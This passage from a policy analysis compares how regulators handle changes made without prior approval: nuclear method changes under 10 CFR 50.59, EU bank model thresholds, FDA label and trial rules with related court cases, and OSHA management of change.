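The criterion also lets owners try other methods, or calculate how sensitive a result is to an assumption, without asking for approval. They may need approval only when they start relying on a new method to show that the plant meets its requirements.

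### Using a method approved for another plant

Under this part of criterion (viii), the direction of the result doesn't matter if the owner changes to a different method that the NRC has already approved for the intended application, because that earlier review takes the place of the direction test. For example, an owner could adopt another supplier's method for analyzing a certain accident, even if it gave more margin, provided that the NRC had approved it for that accident and type of reactor and the owner followed all its conditions. The owner with the damping value of 0.5 percent could likewise use 2 percent without further approval if the NRC had approved a seismic method that used 2 percent and the owner adopted that method's other assumptions too.

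In late 1999 the NRC and the industry disagreed about what counted as an approved method. McKenna reports that NRC representatives first said the approval had to be generic, meaning for general use rather than for one particular plant. Industry representatives wanted owners to be able to decide for themselves whether a method the NRC had approved for one plant suited another.

The NRC's staff explained that this could go wrong because they check a method for one plant only as far as that application requires, and their written evaluation may not mention conditions that happened to be true there. For example, if a plant's license doesn't require it to analyze the rupture of a main feedwater line, the staff would approve its method without considering such a rupture. An engineer at an identical plant might then use the method to analyze that accident.

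The NRC staff might also accept an optimistic equation because the rest of the plant's analysis was pessimistic enough to make up for it. A second plant that borrowed only the equation could get an optimistic result overall. Combining equations from two approved methods could even produce a method that didn't work at all.

NEI replied that the mistakes the staff described came from a lack of understanding and could have happened with a generic approval too. The staff agreed, but said mistakes were less likely with an approval written specifically to explain where the method could be used. This seems right, because a reviewer who knows that others will rely on an approval has a reason to write down its limits.

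By the end of the meeting, the NRC staff were willing to let owners borrow methods if the industry's guide contained suitable safeguards. They wanted owners to have a program for qualifying the people who would use the method, and to identify every condition of the method's NRC approval. Owners wouldn't be allowed to mix parts of different methods or adopt another plant's less restrictive assumptions.

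### The ambiguous sentence in the industry guide

One sentence in the guide that the NRC endorsed in November 2000 blurred the two parts of the definition. It said that a revised method wasn't a departure if its results were essentially the same as, or more conservative than, those of either the previous revision or "another methodology previously accepted by NRC".

The guide's sentence could let an owner choose a convenient method for the comparison. Suppose the limit on containment pressure is 60, the method in the owner's safety report gives 57, and a revised version gives 54. Another method, which the NRC has accepted elsewhere, would give 52. The owner could call the revised result conservative because 54 is closer to the limit than 52, and use it without approval. But the regulation requires the owner to compare 54 with 57, so the revision needs approval because the result has moved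 away from the limit. The owner also couldn't rely on the approval of the other method, because the owner isn't proposing to use that method.

The phrase "previous revision" could also let small changes in the result add up without approval. A supplier may have revised a method several times since the owner described it in the safety report, and an owner who compared each revision only with the one before it might never find a difference large enough to need approval.

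It took the NRC more than 18 years to correct this. A March 2015 review of the lessons from the steam generator failure at the San Onofre plant in California found that a clarification was needed. The draft correction, NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, "Changes, Tests, and Experiments"* (2016), was issued that December. It called the guide's statements "potentially misleading" and said that any comparison must be with the method currently described in the safety report. The final version, NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (2019), also known as Regulatory Guide 1.187, Revision 1, used the milder word "ambiguous" and told owners that the two parts of the definition were distinct. An owner can show either that a change to an element gives conservative or essentially the same results, or that the NRC has approved the different method, but can't combine half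 of one test with half of the other.

The regulation was clear enough throughout, but engineers mostly work from the guide, and in those years the guide's test was easier than the regulation's.

### The proposal to approve the process instead

In July 2026 the NRC proposed another way for owners to change methods without asking each time. It is a form of process approval, in which a regulator approves the procedure for validating changes rather than each change. The NRC would approve an owner's program of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. Verification checks that a computer program solves its equations correctly, validation compares its predictions with measurements from experiments or real plants, and uncertainty quantification estimates how far off the predictions could be.

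To use this route, an owner would first decide which models its program covered. The program would set out how the owner tests a model and what criteria the model must meet before anyone relies on it, with more demanding tests where an error would matter more. The NRC would have to approve the program for the particular method the owner wanted to change. After that, the owner could revise or replace the method, run the tests and use the new version if it met the criteria.

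In the containment example, the owner could adopt the newer model if it passed, even though the calculated pressure falls from 57 to 51. The owner could then use the model to justify leaving the heat exchanger unrepaired, if that change met the other criteria. The need for approval would no longer depend on whether the result moves toward the limit or away from it.

The NRC argues that the present rule may deter owners from using better tools. Many plants' safety reports describe methods that are decades old, and newer ones can be more realistic and accurate. But a more realistic method often gives a result further from the limit, so the owner has to apply for a license amendment. The NRC says that both sides then spend time on requests that improve the quality of the analysis. It also says that other regulators are moving in the same direction, including FDA, which issued guidance in 2023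 on assessing the credibility of computer models.

This is a good argument about accuracy, because there is little reason to distrust a model's lower result just for being lower if the model has predicted many relevant experiments well. But criterion (viii) was also meant to preserve pessimism, and the NRC acknowledges that an approved program would shift attention from a method's "inherent conservatisms" to how owners select and apply methods. Where there is plenty of data, an accurate model with a realistic estimate of its uncertainty could replace that pessimism. For severe or unusual accidents, there may be few relevant experiments, in which case passing the tests would be weaker evidence that the model is accurate.

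The proposal partly limits this risk. The NRC rejected one generic program for all methods because reactors and the physical processes in them differ too much. It would have to approve a suitable process for each method of evaluation, so an owner couldn't win approval for a program on an easy problem and then use it on a hard one. But a flaw in an approved process could affect every later change made under it, and the NRC wouldn't review each one.

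The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the rulemaking in broad terms in its July 24 letter, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). It described the new process as one for low- or medium-risk models, and thought that requiring an approved program made up for the lack of detailed review of some model changes.

The committee and the NRC disagree about who would benefit. The NRC expects the process to be particularly useful for new types of reactor, whose owners could update their methods as they collect data. The committee thought these owners might find it difficult to use because they have little operating experience to test their models against, and that companies with decades of data would find it more attractive. Both could be right at different times, since a new reactor might not qualify until it had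 run for some years.

The committee also asked the NRC to clarify that "modeling and simulation" covers a wide range of work, including the risk models that the other part of the proposal would let owners use to show that a plant change is minimal. If both parts took effect with this wide definition, an owner might be able to revise its risk model under an approved process and then use the revised model to classify its own plant changes. The committee recognized that updating a risk model after the NRC had accepted it could cause problems, but thought experience with peer reviews of these models showed that the problems were manageable. It recommended early audits or inspections of the plant changes that owners approve themselves using risk models. It made no similar recommendation for method changes, although audits would seem just as useful there.

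In *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026), the attorneys general of eleven states asked the NRC to withdraw the whole proposal. They objected that the NRC had allowed only 45 days for comments on such a large and complex rule, and had refused every request for more time. Illinois, which has 11 operating reactors, urged the NRC to keep up independent oversight, inspection and verification. This also applies to method changes, because the owner would carry out checks that the NRC now does. The NRC had not settled these objections when the comment period closed on August 31. It expected to issue the final rule in December, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026).

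### Bank capital models in the European Union

Bank regulators have a similar problem. A large bank in the European Union can get permission to use its own models to estimate the risk that its borrowers won't repay. The models produce a risk-weighted exposure amount, which is roughly the size of the loans adjusted for their risk. The bank must have capital (its owners' money or similar funds that can absorb losses) equal to at least 8 percent of its total risk-weighted amount. If a new version of a model produces a lower amount, the bank needs less capital for the same loans.

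Delegated Regulation 529/2014 sorts changes to these models mainly by how far the calculated risk falls. In the version that the European Commission adopted in 2014, the thresholds for credit risk were:

| Effect of the change on risk-weighted amounts | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| A fall of at least 1.5 percent in the bank's total for credit risk, or of at least 15 percent for the loans that the model covers | Get permission first |
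| A smaller fall, but at least 5 percent for the loans that the model covers | Notify the supervisor before using the change |
| Any smaller fall, or a rise | Notify the supervisor afterwards |

The EU amended its main law on bank capital in 2024, so these figures may change as regulators update the detailed rules.

Suppose a bank's risk-weighted amount for all its credit risk is €200 billion, of which €20 billion comes from mortgages covered by one model. A new version of the model lowers the mortgage figure to €18 billion, a fall of 10 percent for the mortgages and 1 percent for the bank, so the bank must give advance notice but doesn't need permission. Its minimum capital falls by 8 percent of €2 billion, or €160 million. If the new version lowered the mortgage figure to €16.8 billion, the falls would be 16 percent and 1.6 percent, and either one would require the bank to get permission.

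The bank-wide threshold matters most for models that cover a large share of the loans. If the model covered €60 billion of the total, a 6 percent fall would be €3.6 billion, or 1.8 percent of the bank's total. The bank would then need permission, even though the fall was well below 15 percent.

The bank has to calculate these percentages for the same loans on the same date, so that a change in its lending doesn't hide the effect of the new model. The NRC's rule for comparing two versions of a method at the same plant conditions has the same purpose.

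The percentage thresholds are directional, because only a fall in calculated risk can trigger them. But the regulation also requires permission for some kinds of change whatever their effect on calculated risk. These include certain changes to the definition of default, which decides when the bank counts a borrower as having failed to pay. A bank that adopted a stricter definition might therefore have to wait for permission even if its calculated risk went up. This is sensible, since every later estimate depends on that definition, and a change's effect on today's loans may not predict its effect in a recession.

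When a bank is unsure how to classify a change, the regulation requires it to choose the stricter class, whereas NEI's guide to the nuclear rule tells engineers to treat a doubtful increase in accident frequency as negligible. The regulation also forbids a bank to split one material change into several smaller ones. This doesn't entirely prevent gradual reductions, because a bank may have good reasons to revise a model more than once. Two revisions that each lowered the mortgage figure by 14 percent would lower it by about 26 percent in total, and if the mortgages were a small enough part of the bank's business, neither would reach a threshold for permission. But the supervisor would hear about each revision before the bank used it, and could notice the pattern. A reactor owner that makes a series of small changes might not report any of them until almost two years later.

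## How drug makers can strengthen a warning before the regulator approves it

Since 1965, FDA has let drug makers put some safety changes on a label before the agency approves them. According to the Federal Register (2013), this began as a policy of not taking action against companies that made such changes, because FDA wanted them made "at the earliest possible time". The policy later became part of 21 CFR 314.70, the regulation on changes to approved drugs.

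The regulation gives a company four ways to report a change. It can apply and wait for approval, give 30 days' notice, make the change as soon as FDA receives the application, or describe the change in its next annual report. The 30-day route is for manufacturing changes, so a change to a label's wording takes one of the other three. The annual report is for trivial edits and for details such as how the company supplies the drug.

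FDA calls the immediate route "changes being effected". These are the main safety changes that the eCFR lists under it, with what happens if a company wants to do the reverse:

| Subject | Change allowed at once | Reverse change |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings, precautions, side effects and reasons not to use the drug | Add or strengthen one | Prior approval |
| Abuse, dependence, psychological effects and overdose | Add or strengthen a statement | Prior approval |
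| Dosage and administration | Add or strengthen an instruction meant to make use safer | Prior approval |
| What the drug treats and how well it works | Delete a false, misleading or unsupported claim | Prior approval |
| Quality tests | Add a test | Usually prior approval |

FDA can also ask a company to use the immediate route for a label change that would normally need prior approval.

The regulation requires prior approval for every label change except the ones it lists. It doesn't list deleting or weakening a warning, so those changes need approval. The nuclear rule instead lists the changes that need approval and lets owners make the rest without it. The difference matters most for changes that are hard to classify. Suppose a label warns all patients about kidney damage, and the company wants to replace this with a more strongly worded warning only for patients over 65. This would strengthen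 the warning for older patients and remove it for everyone else. The company would probably have to wait for approval, because the change doesn't simply add or strengthen a warning.

The same distinction applies to manufacturing changes. A drug's specification lists the tests it must pass and the results that count as passing. If a company starts testing its tablets for one more impurity, it can ship them as soon as FDA receives the application. To drop the test later, or to allow more of the impurity, it normally has to wait for FDA's approval.

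There are exceptions. A company can relax or delete a test with 30 days' notice to match an official compendium (a published book of drug standards), if the change is consistent with FDA's other requirements. Presumably this is because people outside the company have already judged the looser standard good enough. A company can also extend a drug's expiration date and mention it only in the annual report, if it has tested production batches for the full new shelf life under a protocol in the approved application.

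The rule on expiration dates is a small example of process approval, and paragraph (e) of the regulation has a more general one. A company can ask FDA to approve a protocol for a type of manufacturing change. The protocol lists the tests the company will run and the results it must get. After approval, the company may be able to make changes of that type by a faster route. FDA has since extended this idea to medical devices that use AI.

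### When a company may not add a warning

A company can add a warning without waiting for FDA approval only if it has newly acquired information and enough evidence that the drug causes the harm. FDA added these conditions to the regulation in 2008 and explained why in *Supplemental Applications Proposing Labeling Changes for Approved Drugs, Biologics, and Medical Devices* (2008).

"Newly acquired" means new to FDA. If a company has known about a side effect for years without telling the agency, the information still qualifies, because excluding it would make patients wait even longer for the warning. A new analysis of old data can qualify too. In either case, the information has to reveal a risk of a different type, or one that is more severe or more frequent, than the company's earlier submissions showed. The condition mainly stops a company from rewriting a label because it has changed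 its mind about evidence FDA has already considered.

For the label's section on warnings and precautions, the company needs "reasonable evidence of a causal association" between the drug and the harm. FDA says that evidence can meet this standard without showing that the drug more likely than not causes the harm. The list of adverse reactions requires only "some basis to believe" that it does. Ten cases of liver failure might justify a warning if the patients had recently started the drug and their doctors could find no other cause, but might not if millions of elderly patients take the drug and many of them already had liver disease.

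FDA said it wanted to keep labels scientifically accurate and to prevent overwarning, which may put people off a useful drug or distract them from more important warnings. Both effects are plausible, but the notice gives no figures for how often either happens.

FDA received roughly 20 comments on the proposal. Several commenters objected that it would make it harder for companies to warn about new risks. Some suggested a higher standard of evidence for when a company must warn and a lower one for when it may, so that a company with suggestive but weak evidence could choose to warn. FDA refused because it thought that the law limited warnings as well as requiring them, and that an unsubstantiated warning could be illegal.

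Companies therefore have less freedom to tighten a label than the phrase "changes being effected" suggests. A company must update its label if new evidence of a serious hazard meets the standard, or it can face regulatory action or criminal penalties, and it can't use the immediate route if the evidence falls short. This leaves hardly any room for optional caution, although FDA tells companies to consult it when they are in doubt. One commenter warned that companies might use the evidence standard as an excuse for delay. The duty to update makes delay riskier, but companies can still be tempted to wait because people can disagree about when evidence becomes "reasonable".

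Some well-supported warnings also need prior approval because of where they appear. One such place is the Medication Guide, a leaflet for patients that comes with some drugs. Another is the part of a label that describes a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, a set of special precautions that FDA requires for certain drugs. If the strategy requires regular liver tests, for example, the company can immediately strengthen the warning about liver damage, but it needs prior approval to change the testing requirement.

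The broadest limit of this kind applies to Highlights, the summary at the top of newer labels. FDA introduced Highlights in 2006 and required prior approval for most changes to it, because complicated information is hard to summarize well. But Highlights contains the most important safety information, so the most serious new warnings can require prior approval when less serious ones don't. Older labels have no Highlights, so this requirement doesn't apply to them, even for the same warning.

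In practice this is a small step, because FDA typically waives the limit or requests the change itself when a company asks to change Highlights without waiting, according to its *Withdrawal of Proposed Rule on Supplemental Applications Proposing Labeling Changes* (2018). FDA proposed removing the limit in 2013 because experience had shown it to be unnecessary, but later withdrew the whole proposal. A company with an urgent warning therefore still has to ask first and depends on a quick answer.

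### What happens if FDA disagrees

FDA reviews every label change a company makes by the immediate route, along with the data behind it. It can accept the change, reject it or ask for different wording. The route therefore gets changes to patients sooner but doesn't save FDA's reviewers much work. The nuclear rule saves the regulator more work, because the NRC doesn't have to review each change an owner makes without approval.

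If FDA finds that a change didn't qualify, it treats the application as one that needs prior approval, and the company must stop distributing the drug with the new label. The Federal Register notice describes this as FDA's longstanding practice. The company must return to the previous label, which may mean replacing the new one on its website and putting the old leaflet back in the box as soon as feasible or at the next printing. Some patients may therefore see a rejected warning for a while, but this is a much smaller problem than having to recall a drug that has already hurt people.

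The regulation itself is less clear. The paragraph that lets FDA order a company to stop distributing a product covers only manufacturing changes. FDA's 2013 proposal would have extended it to label changes but never took effect. FDA can still act against a company if an added warning makes the label false or misleading.

There are few figures on how much work these label changes create. In 2013 FDA estimated that letting generic drug makers use this route would lead to about 20 applications a year from 15 companies, and that each application would take about 12 hours to prepare. This forecast covers only generic drugs, and FDA didn't estimate how many of the warnings it would reject or rewrite.

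### How permission to act became a duty in court

An injured patient can sue a drug maker under state law for failing to give an adequate warning. The company may reply that federal law preempts, or overrides, the state claim. One ground for preemption is that the company couldn't have obeyed both laws. If FDA had to approve every new warning in advance, the company could argue that federal law prevented it from adding one in time. The immediate route weakens this defense, because the company could have added the warning before FDA answered.

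The US Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine lost part of her arm after a clinic injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan, and she argued that the label should have warned more strongly against the method of injection. The Court found that Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for approval, and that federal law would preempt her claim only if clear evidence showed that FDA would have rejected the change. The Court stressed that a drug's maker is always responsible for the label, even after FDA has approved it.

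FDA had taken nearly the opposite view. In a 2008 notice, published while the case was before the Court, it argued that federal law preempted claims against a label that FDA had approved after learning of the risk. It also argued that a company couldn't be liable for leaving out a warning that failed the test for the immediate route. The conditions on adding a warning therefore affected lawsuits as well as labels, because it was harder for a patient to blame a company for omitting a warning that it couldn't add without approval.

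*PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) had the opposite result because the defendants made generic drugs. A generic drug copies a brand-name drug and must carry the same label. Its maker can use the immediate route only to match a change to the brand-name label or when FDA asks it to. The patients developed a severe movement disorder after taking generic metoclopramide, a stomach drug, and argued that its label should have carried a stronger warning. The Court held that federal law preempted their claims because the makers couldn't have strengthened the label on their own.

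After these two decisions, a patient's right to sue over a missing warning could depend on which version of a drug the pharmacist dispensed. FDA also pointed out that the second decision reduced generic makers' incentive to look for new risks and keep their labels up to date.

### The proposal to include generic drugs

In November 2013 FDA proposed letting generic makers strengthen a warning without waiting for approval, even if their label would temporarily differ from the brand-name one. The maker would send its evidence to the brand-name company when it applied to FDA. FDA would post the change on a public web page, consider comments and data from the other makers, and settle on one wording. The other generic makers would then have 30 days to submit matching labels.

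FDA had good reasons for the change. By 2013 about 80 percent of the drugs dispensed in the United States were generic, and where a generic version existed, pharmacists dispensed it about 94 percent of the time. Brand-name companies sometimes stopped selling a drug once it had generic competitors. Important risks also came to light late, when a drug could already have many generic versions. A study by Lester and colleagues, cited in the Federal Register notice, looked at the safety-related label changes that FDA made in 2010 and found that the median change came 11 years after the drug's approval. For new reasons not to use a drug at all, the median was 13 years.

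Generic makers and others replied that one generic company doesn't usually have enough data to judge a new risk. This objection is serious because a company may see a cluster of injuries among its own customers without knowing how common such injuries are among everyone who takes the drug, and the brand-name company is more likely to have the original trial results. FDA's plan to collect evidence from all the makers would have helped with the final decision, but by then the first maker's warning would already have been on its label.

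Commenters also worried that doctors would see different warnings on versions of the same drug, and that patients might lose confidence in generics. With only 20 applications expected a year, the confusion might have been limited. Lawsuits were a bigger concern, because the proposal might have exposed generic makers to the kind that the Supreme Court had just blocked. Commenters said the resulting costs could raise prices or drive some makers out of the market. FDA estimated the net cost to society at no more than $25,852 a year, but that figure covered preparing and reviewing applications.

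FDA held a public meeting in March 2015 and withdrew the proposal in December 2018. It said the proposal had "significant potential downsides" and that the agency could better use its resources on other work, such as updating the labels of older cancer drugs. Generic makers still have to keep their labels accurate, but they must apply and wait for approval before adding a warning of their own.

For some old drugs, no company can add a new warning immediately unless FDA asks for it. When a brand-name company stops selling a drug and asks FDA to withdraw its approval, the company can no longer update the label, and the generic makers can't use the immediate route on their own initiative. These drugs have been in use the longest, so rare side effects have had the most time to appear.

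### Proving that FDA would have refused

*Wyeth* left open what counts as clear evidence that FDA would have rejected a warning. The Supreme Court addressed this question in *Merck Sharp & Dohme v. Albrecht* (2019), a case about the osteoporosis drug Fosamax. Under the Court's test, quoted in Merck's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025), the company must have fully informed FDA of the justifications for the warning, and FDA must have told the company that it wouldn't approve a label change to include it. The Court also held that a judge, not a jury, decides whether the company has shown this.

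The test was hard to apply even to Fosamax. Patients sued Merck, saying the drug had caused unusual thighbone fractures. Merck had proposed a warning, but FDA had rejected it. A federal appeals court found the rejection letter ambiguous, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn's article *Supreme Court Has a Chance to Re-Clarify Albrecht Impossibility Preemption Test*. FDA might have thought there was too little evidence that Fosamax caused the fractures, or it might have objected to the wording, which referred to stress fractures in general and so might have misidentified the risk. If the wording was the problem, FDA might have accepted a better-worded warning. The court held that in such a close case it had to choose the reading that let the lawsuits continue.

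The ruling reversed a judgment for Merck in 1,046 cases (Mealey's, *U.S. Supreme Court Won’t Review Fosamax MDL Ruling On Preemption*, 2025). The Supreme Court declined to review the ruling on June 16, 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Fosamax Warning Label Dispute Won’t Get Renewed High Court Look*, 2025).

FDA could avoid some of these disputes by explaining its refusals clearly. In 2008 one commenter asked it to respond to every application under the immediate route in writing, with reasons, but FDA saw no compelling justification for this. The Fosamax litigation suggests there is one, because Merck and the patients would have known their legal positions much sooner if FDA's letter had made clear whether the problem was the evidence or the wording.

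Lawsuits over Pfizer's contraceptive injection Depo-Provera raised the related question of whether FDA's refusal to approve a warning still protects a company after FDA reverses its decision. More than 1,000 women sued Pfizer for not warning them about meningioma, a type of brain tumor. *FDA adds brain tumor warning to Depo-Provera label*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that FDA rejected Pfizer's first request for a warning in 2024 and that Pfizer submitted an amended one in June 2025. FDA approved the warning that December.

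Pfizer had already asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida to rule that federal law preempted the claims, and the judge had heard arguments in September. After FDA approved the warning, the judge asked both sides what difference the approval made, according to the court's *Pretrial Order No. 30* (2026). She had not ruled by June 2026, when the two sides reached an agreement that would let eligible women resolve their claims. She then postponed her ruling, according to the court's *Pretrial Order No. 30A* (2026).

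The case also shows how long prior approval can take. Epocrates' *FDA adds brain tumor warning to Depo‑Provera label* (2025) lists the change as a prior-approval application. FDA approved it about six months after the amended request, and the label had no meningioma warning during that time. Pfizer might not have been able to avoid the delay entirely, because the change also altered the Medication Guide.

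Drug companies have a reason to propose warnings early, because a clear refusal from FDA can protect them in later lawsuits. This probably gets some useful warnings onto labels sooner. It may also encourage companies to propose warnings mainly to protect themselves, which makes FDA's evidence standard more important.

### Pesticides, whose makers must wait

Pesticide makers have no comparable route for hazard warnings. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves the label when it registers a pesticide, and the maker needs approval again before adding a hazard warning. This requirement helped Monsanto avoid liability in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026).

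John Durnell used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the blood. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label had no cancer warning. The EPA had repeatedly concluded that Roundup's active ingredient, glyphosate, was unlikely to cause cancer, and had approved the label without one. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against Durnell by seven votes to two. Federal pesticide law forbids states to impose labeling requirements that differ from federal ones, and the majority held that the jury's verdict imposed such a requirement.

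The dissenting justices, Ketanji Brown Jackson and Neil Gorsuch, thought the state claim matched federal law, which also prohibits selling a pesticide without adequate warnings. They also disputed whether Monsanto needed approval to add a cancer warning, because the EPA regulation at issue refers to "acute" hazards and cancer develops slowly. The majority disagreed, and said that even if Monsanto could have added the warning on its own, a state couldn't require it because EPA hadn't.

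The result therefore rests on both the statute's ban on different state requirements and the lack of an immediate route. Medical devices show that such a ban can matter more than whether an immediate route exists. FDA lets device makers strengthen some warnings before approval, much as drug makers can. But the law on medical devices has a ban like the one for pesticides, and in 2008 the Supreme Court held that it blocked state claims over a device that had gone through FDA's full approval process. The law on prescription drugs has no such ban, so cases about them depend on what a company could have done without permission.

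Durnell also raised the problem of delay, since evidence of a danger may appear after EPA has approved a label. The U.S. Supreme Court majority thought EPA had enough ways to respond. Pesticide makers have to report new evidence of harm, EPA can require a new warning at any time, and anyone can petition it to act. These are real protections, but under each of them EPA has to decide before the warning can be added. A drug maker with good evidence can often warn people while FDA is still deciding.

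FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Backs Monsanto in Fight Against Roundup Warning Claims*, another law firm's analysis, concludes that the decision doesn't directly change the law for brand-name drugs. It adds that drug makers may still cite the decision by analogy where FDA has specifically considered a risk.

### Clinical trials and immediate hazards

A similar exception applies to experiments on people. Before a company tests a new drug, it writes a protocol that sets out who will take part, what doses they will get and how doctors will monitor them. Under FDA's rule for protocol changes (21 CFR 312.30), the company must submit any change that significantly affects participants' safety to FDA before making it. The company must also first get approval from an institutional review board, a committee that protects the people in the trial, but it doesn't have to wait for FDA's approval.

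This ordinary procedure applies whether a change loosens or tightens safety precautions. The regulation's examples of changes that must go through it include both dropping a test that monitors safety and adding one to reduce the risk of a side effect. One reason may be that even a well-meant change can affect the participants or spoil the experiment. An extra biopsy, for example, might detect liver damage earlier but carries a risk of bleeding.

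As an exception, the company can immediately make a change meant to eliminate an "apparent immediate hazard" to participants, and tell FDA and the review board afterwards. For example, if three people on the highest dose develop dangerous heart rhythms within a day, the researchers can stop giving that dose without waiting for the board to meet, even though they don't yet know whether the drug caused the problem.

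Researchers running a clinical trial need less evidence to act without prior review than a company needs to add a warning to a drug label, because the hazard only has to be apparent. The lower standard makes sense because a mistaken warning can stay on a label for years and affect everyone who might take the drug, while a needless pause in a trial affects far fewer people. If researchers stop a dose because of heart problems that turn out to have another cause, they can ask the review board to let them resume it. But the exception for trials covers fewer situations. A company can warn about a cancer that takes 20 years to develop before the regulator approves the warning, whereas researchers can skip prior review only when the danger is immediate.

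## Management of change in chemical plants

US chemical plants have to review safety improvements in advance, just like other changes, but they don't need OSHA's approval for either. OSHA's management-of-change rule, 29 CFR 1910.119(l), applies to processes involving large amounts of dangerous chemicals, such as 10,000 pounds or more of a flammable gas.

### What the company does before and after a change

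Suppose a company wants to run a reactor 10 degrees hotter so that it makes more product. According to the eCFR, the company's written procedures must make sure that people address five matters before the change:

- **Technical basis.** Engineers would explain why the extra heat should speed up the reaction and why the equipment can take it.
- **Effect on safety and health.** They might find that operators would have less time to stop a runaway reaction, which produces heat faster than the plant can remove it.
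- **Operating procedures.** Operators may need a new temperature at which to shut the reactor down.
- **Time period.** The change might be permanent, or last only until the company has filled a large order.
- **Authorization.** The company has to settle who must approve the change.

Paragraph (l) doesn't specify how much extra risk is acceptable. If the review finds that the hotter reactor is slightly more likely to explode, the paragraph lets whoever the company has put in charge decide whether to go ahead, although other safety rules still apply.

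The company also mostly decides how much scrutiny a change gets. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* suggests that a checklist and one authorized reviewer may be enough for a minor, well-understood change. For a complex change, it suggests a formal hazard study and approval by the operations, maintenance and safety departments. These guidelines sort changes by size and complexity rather than by whether they make the plant more or less safe.

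Before the reactor starts up again, the company must train everyone whose work the change affects. Some companies wanted to limit this training to the people who operate the process. OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992) says the agency refused because maintenance workers or contractors who didn't know about a change might cause an accident by doing their jobs as they always had.

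The company must also update its operating procedures and its safety information, which includes the plant's diagrams and its upper and lower limits for temperature and pressure. These documents are the baseline for the next change. At least every five years, a team must update the hazard analysis of the whole process to match the current plant. This gives the team a regular chance to notice the combined effect of many small changes, which the nuclear rule doesn't provide.

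The rule covers changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities. OSHA added procedures to its original proposal after Air Products argued that a new procedure deserved the same scrutiny as new piping. The list still doesn't mention staffing, which can matter as much. An article by France's bureau for the analysis of industrial accidents, in Loss Prevention Bulletin (2019), describes a detergent plant that abolished the night shift responsible for moving bleach between tanks and packaging lines. Four months later, a technician without training on the transfer controls started a pump before opening the valve. The pressure surge knocked a section of pipe loose, and about 83 tonnes of dilute bleach leaked.

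### What counts as a replacement in kind

The exemption for replacements in kind keeps ordinary repairs out of the review. OSHA defines a replacement in kind as one that satisfies the design specification. It took this definition from a comment by Exxon, which said the term shouldn't mean the same brand and model number.

If a company replaces a worn-out pump with one from another manufacturer that has the same flow, pressure and materials, the new pump is a replacement in kind. But suppose the specification gives only a minimum pressure. A pump that can produce far more pressure than the old one would satisfy the specification, so the company could install it without a review. If somebody later closed a valve downstream, the new pump might burst a pipe that the old one couldn't have damaged.

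Replacing a steel valve with a brass one is another borderline case, which OSHA mentions as a subtle change that the company needs to evaluate. The brass valve clearly isn't a replacement in kind if the specification calls for steel, but a mechanic could reasonably think it is if the specification gives only the valve's size and pressure rating. The swap might be harmless in a water line, but ammonia can make brass crack.

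In both cases, the exemption is safe only if the specification covers the properties that affect safety. A French chemical plant had a similar problem in 2013 when it bought aluminum hydroxide from a new supplier. According to the Loss Prevention Bulletin, the company tested the new material mainly for particle size and didn't test how much heat it gave off when it reacted. The new material was more reactive than the old one, and the reactor ejected two tonnes of hot chemicals. Technicians had noticed the difference in earlier production but hadn't reported it. Suppliers also sometimes alter a hose or a sensor without telling their customers, so the plant changes without anyone there deciding to change it.

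### Why engineers review safety improvements too

A new safety device can create a hazard elsewhere in the plant. A relief valve keeps a vessel from bursting by letting out some of its contents, so engineers have to work out where they will go and whether the pipes there can take them. An interlock, which automatically stops equipment or closes a valve when a reading goes out of range, might protect one tank but leave a pump pushing against a closed pipe. Even a new alarm takes some of the operators' attention away from the alarms they already have.

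The Loss Prevention Bulletin describes a 2011 tank overflow at a French refinery. The refinery was replacing the level sensors on its tanks, and the new ones, which weren't fully working yet, kept setting off false alarms in the control room. One night, workers mistakenly set up a full tank to receive more diesel. The alarm system detected the mistake, but the technicians didn't pick out that alarm among all the others. The tank began to overflow at about 4 a.m., and an employee noticed about an hour later. The refinery recovered 1,000 cubic meters of fuel from the basin around the tank.

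The sensors weren't the only cause. A worker had also closed the wrong valve after somebody put its tag on backwards. But a level sensor is meant to prevent overfilling, so engineers who sorted changes by their expected effect on safety would probably have classed the new sensors as tightening or neutral.

Another French accident involved devices that had been in place for much longer. An oil depot had added automatic closures to the drain on a tank's floating roof, presumably to keep fuel from escaping through it. Nobody checked afterwards whether the drain could still carry away enough water. During exceptional rain in 2014, water collected on the roof and it began to sink. The base of a valve that the depot had added in the 1990s then hit the bottom of the tank and opened, which let petrol onto the roof and made it sink faster. (At the Fermi 1 nuclear reactor, too, a part added for safety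 contributed to an accident.)

Stopping work can also be dangerous. OSHA originally proposed that companies correct any equipment outside its acceptable limits before using it again. Several companies objected that this would force plants to shut down suddenly, and that shutdowns and startups are themselves dangerous. They also had a financial reason to object, but OSHA was convinced. The final rule lets a company keep a plant running if it takes the necessary safety measures and makes the repair in a timely way.

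Reviewing protective changes delays them, but people at a chemical plant can approve a simple one the same day. Nuclear plants exempt beneficial changes from further review, but the difference is smaller than it appears because someone must still examine a change to decide that it is beneficial. For a simple change, this may take about as long as completing a chemical plant's checklist.

### The Flixborough explosion

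Engineers usually trace management of change to the June 1974 explosion at Flixborough, a chemical plant in England. The plant processed cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, in a series of connected reactors. Corrosion had damaged one of them, so the company took it out for repair and used temporary piping to keep the others running. The piping failed, and the explosion killed 28 people and injured 89, according to *The Contribution of Management of Change to Process Safety Accident* (Piong, Chin and colleagues, 2017).

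The company had intended to use the piping only until the reactor was ready to go back in. The public inquiry recommended that companies put temporary changes to equipment through a formal safety review and carry them out as they would a new permanent installation. When OSHA wrote its rule, it said many of the incidents it had reviewed resulted from some kind of change, and gave Flixborough as its example.

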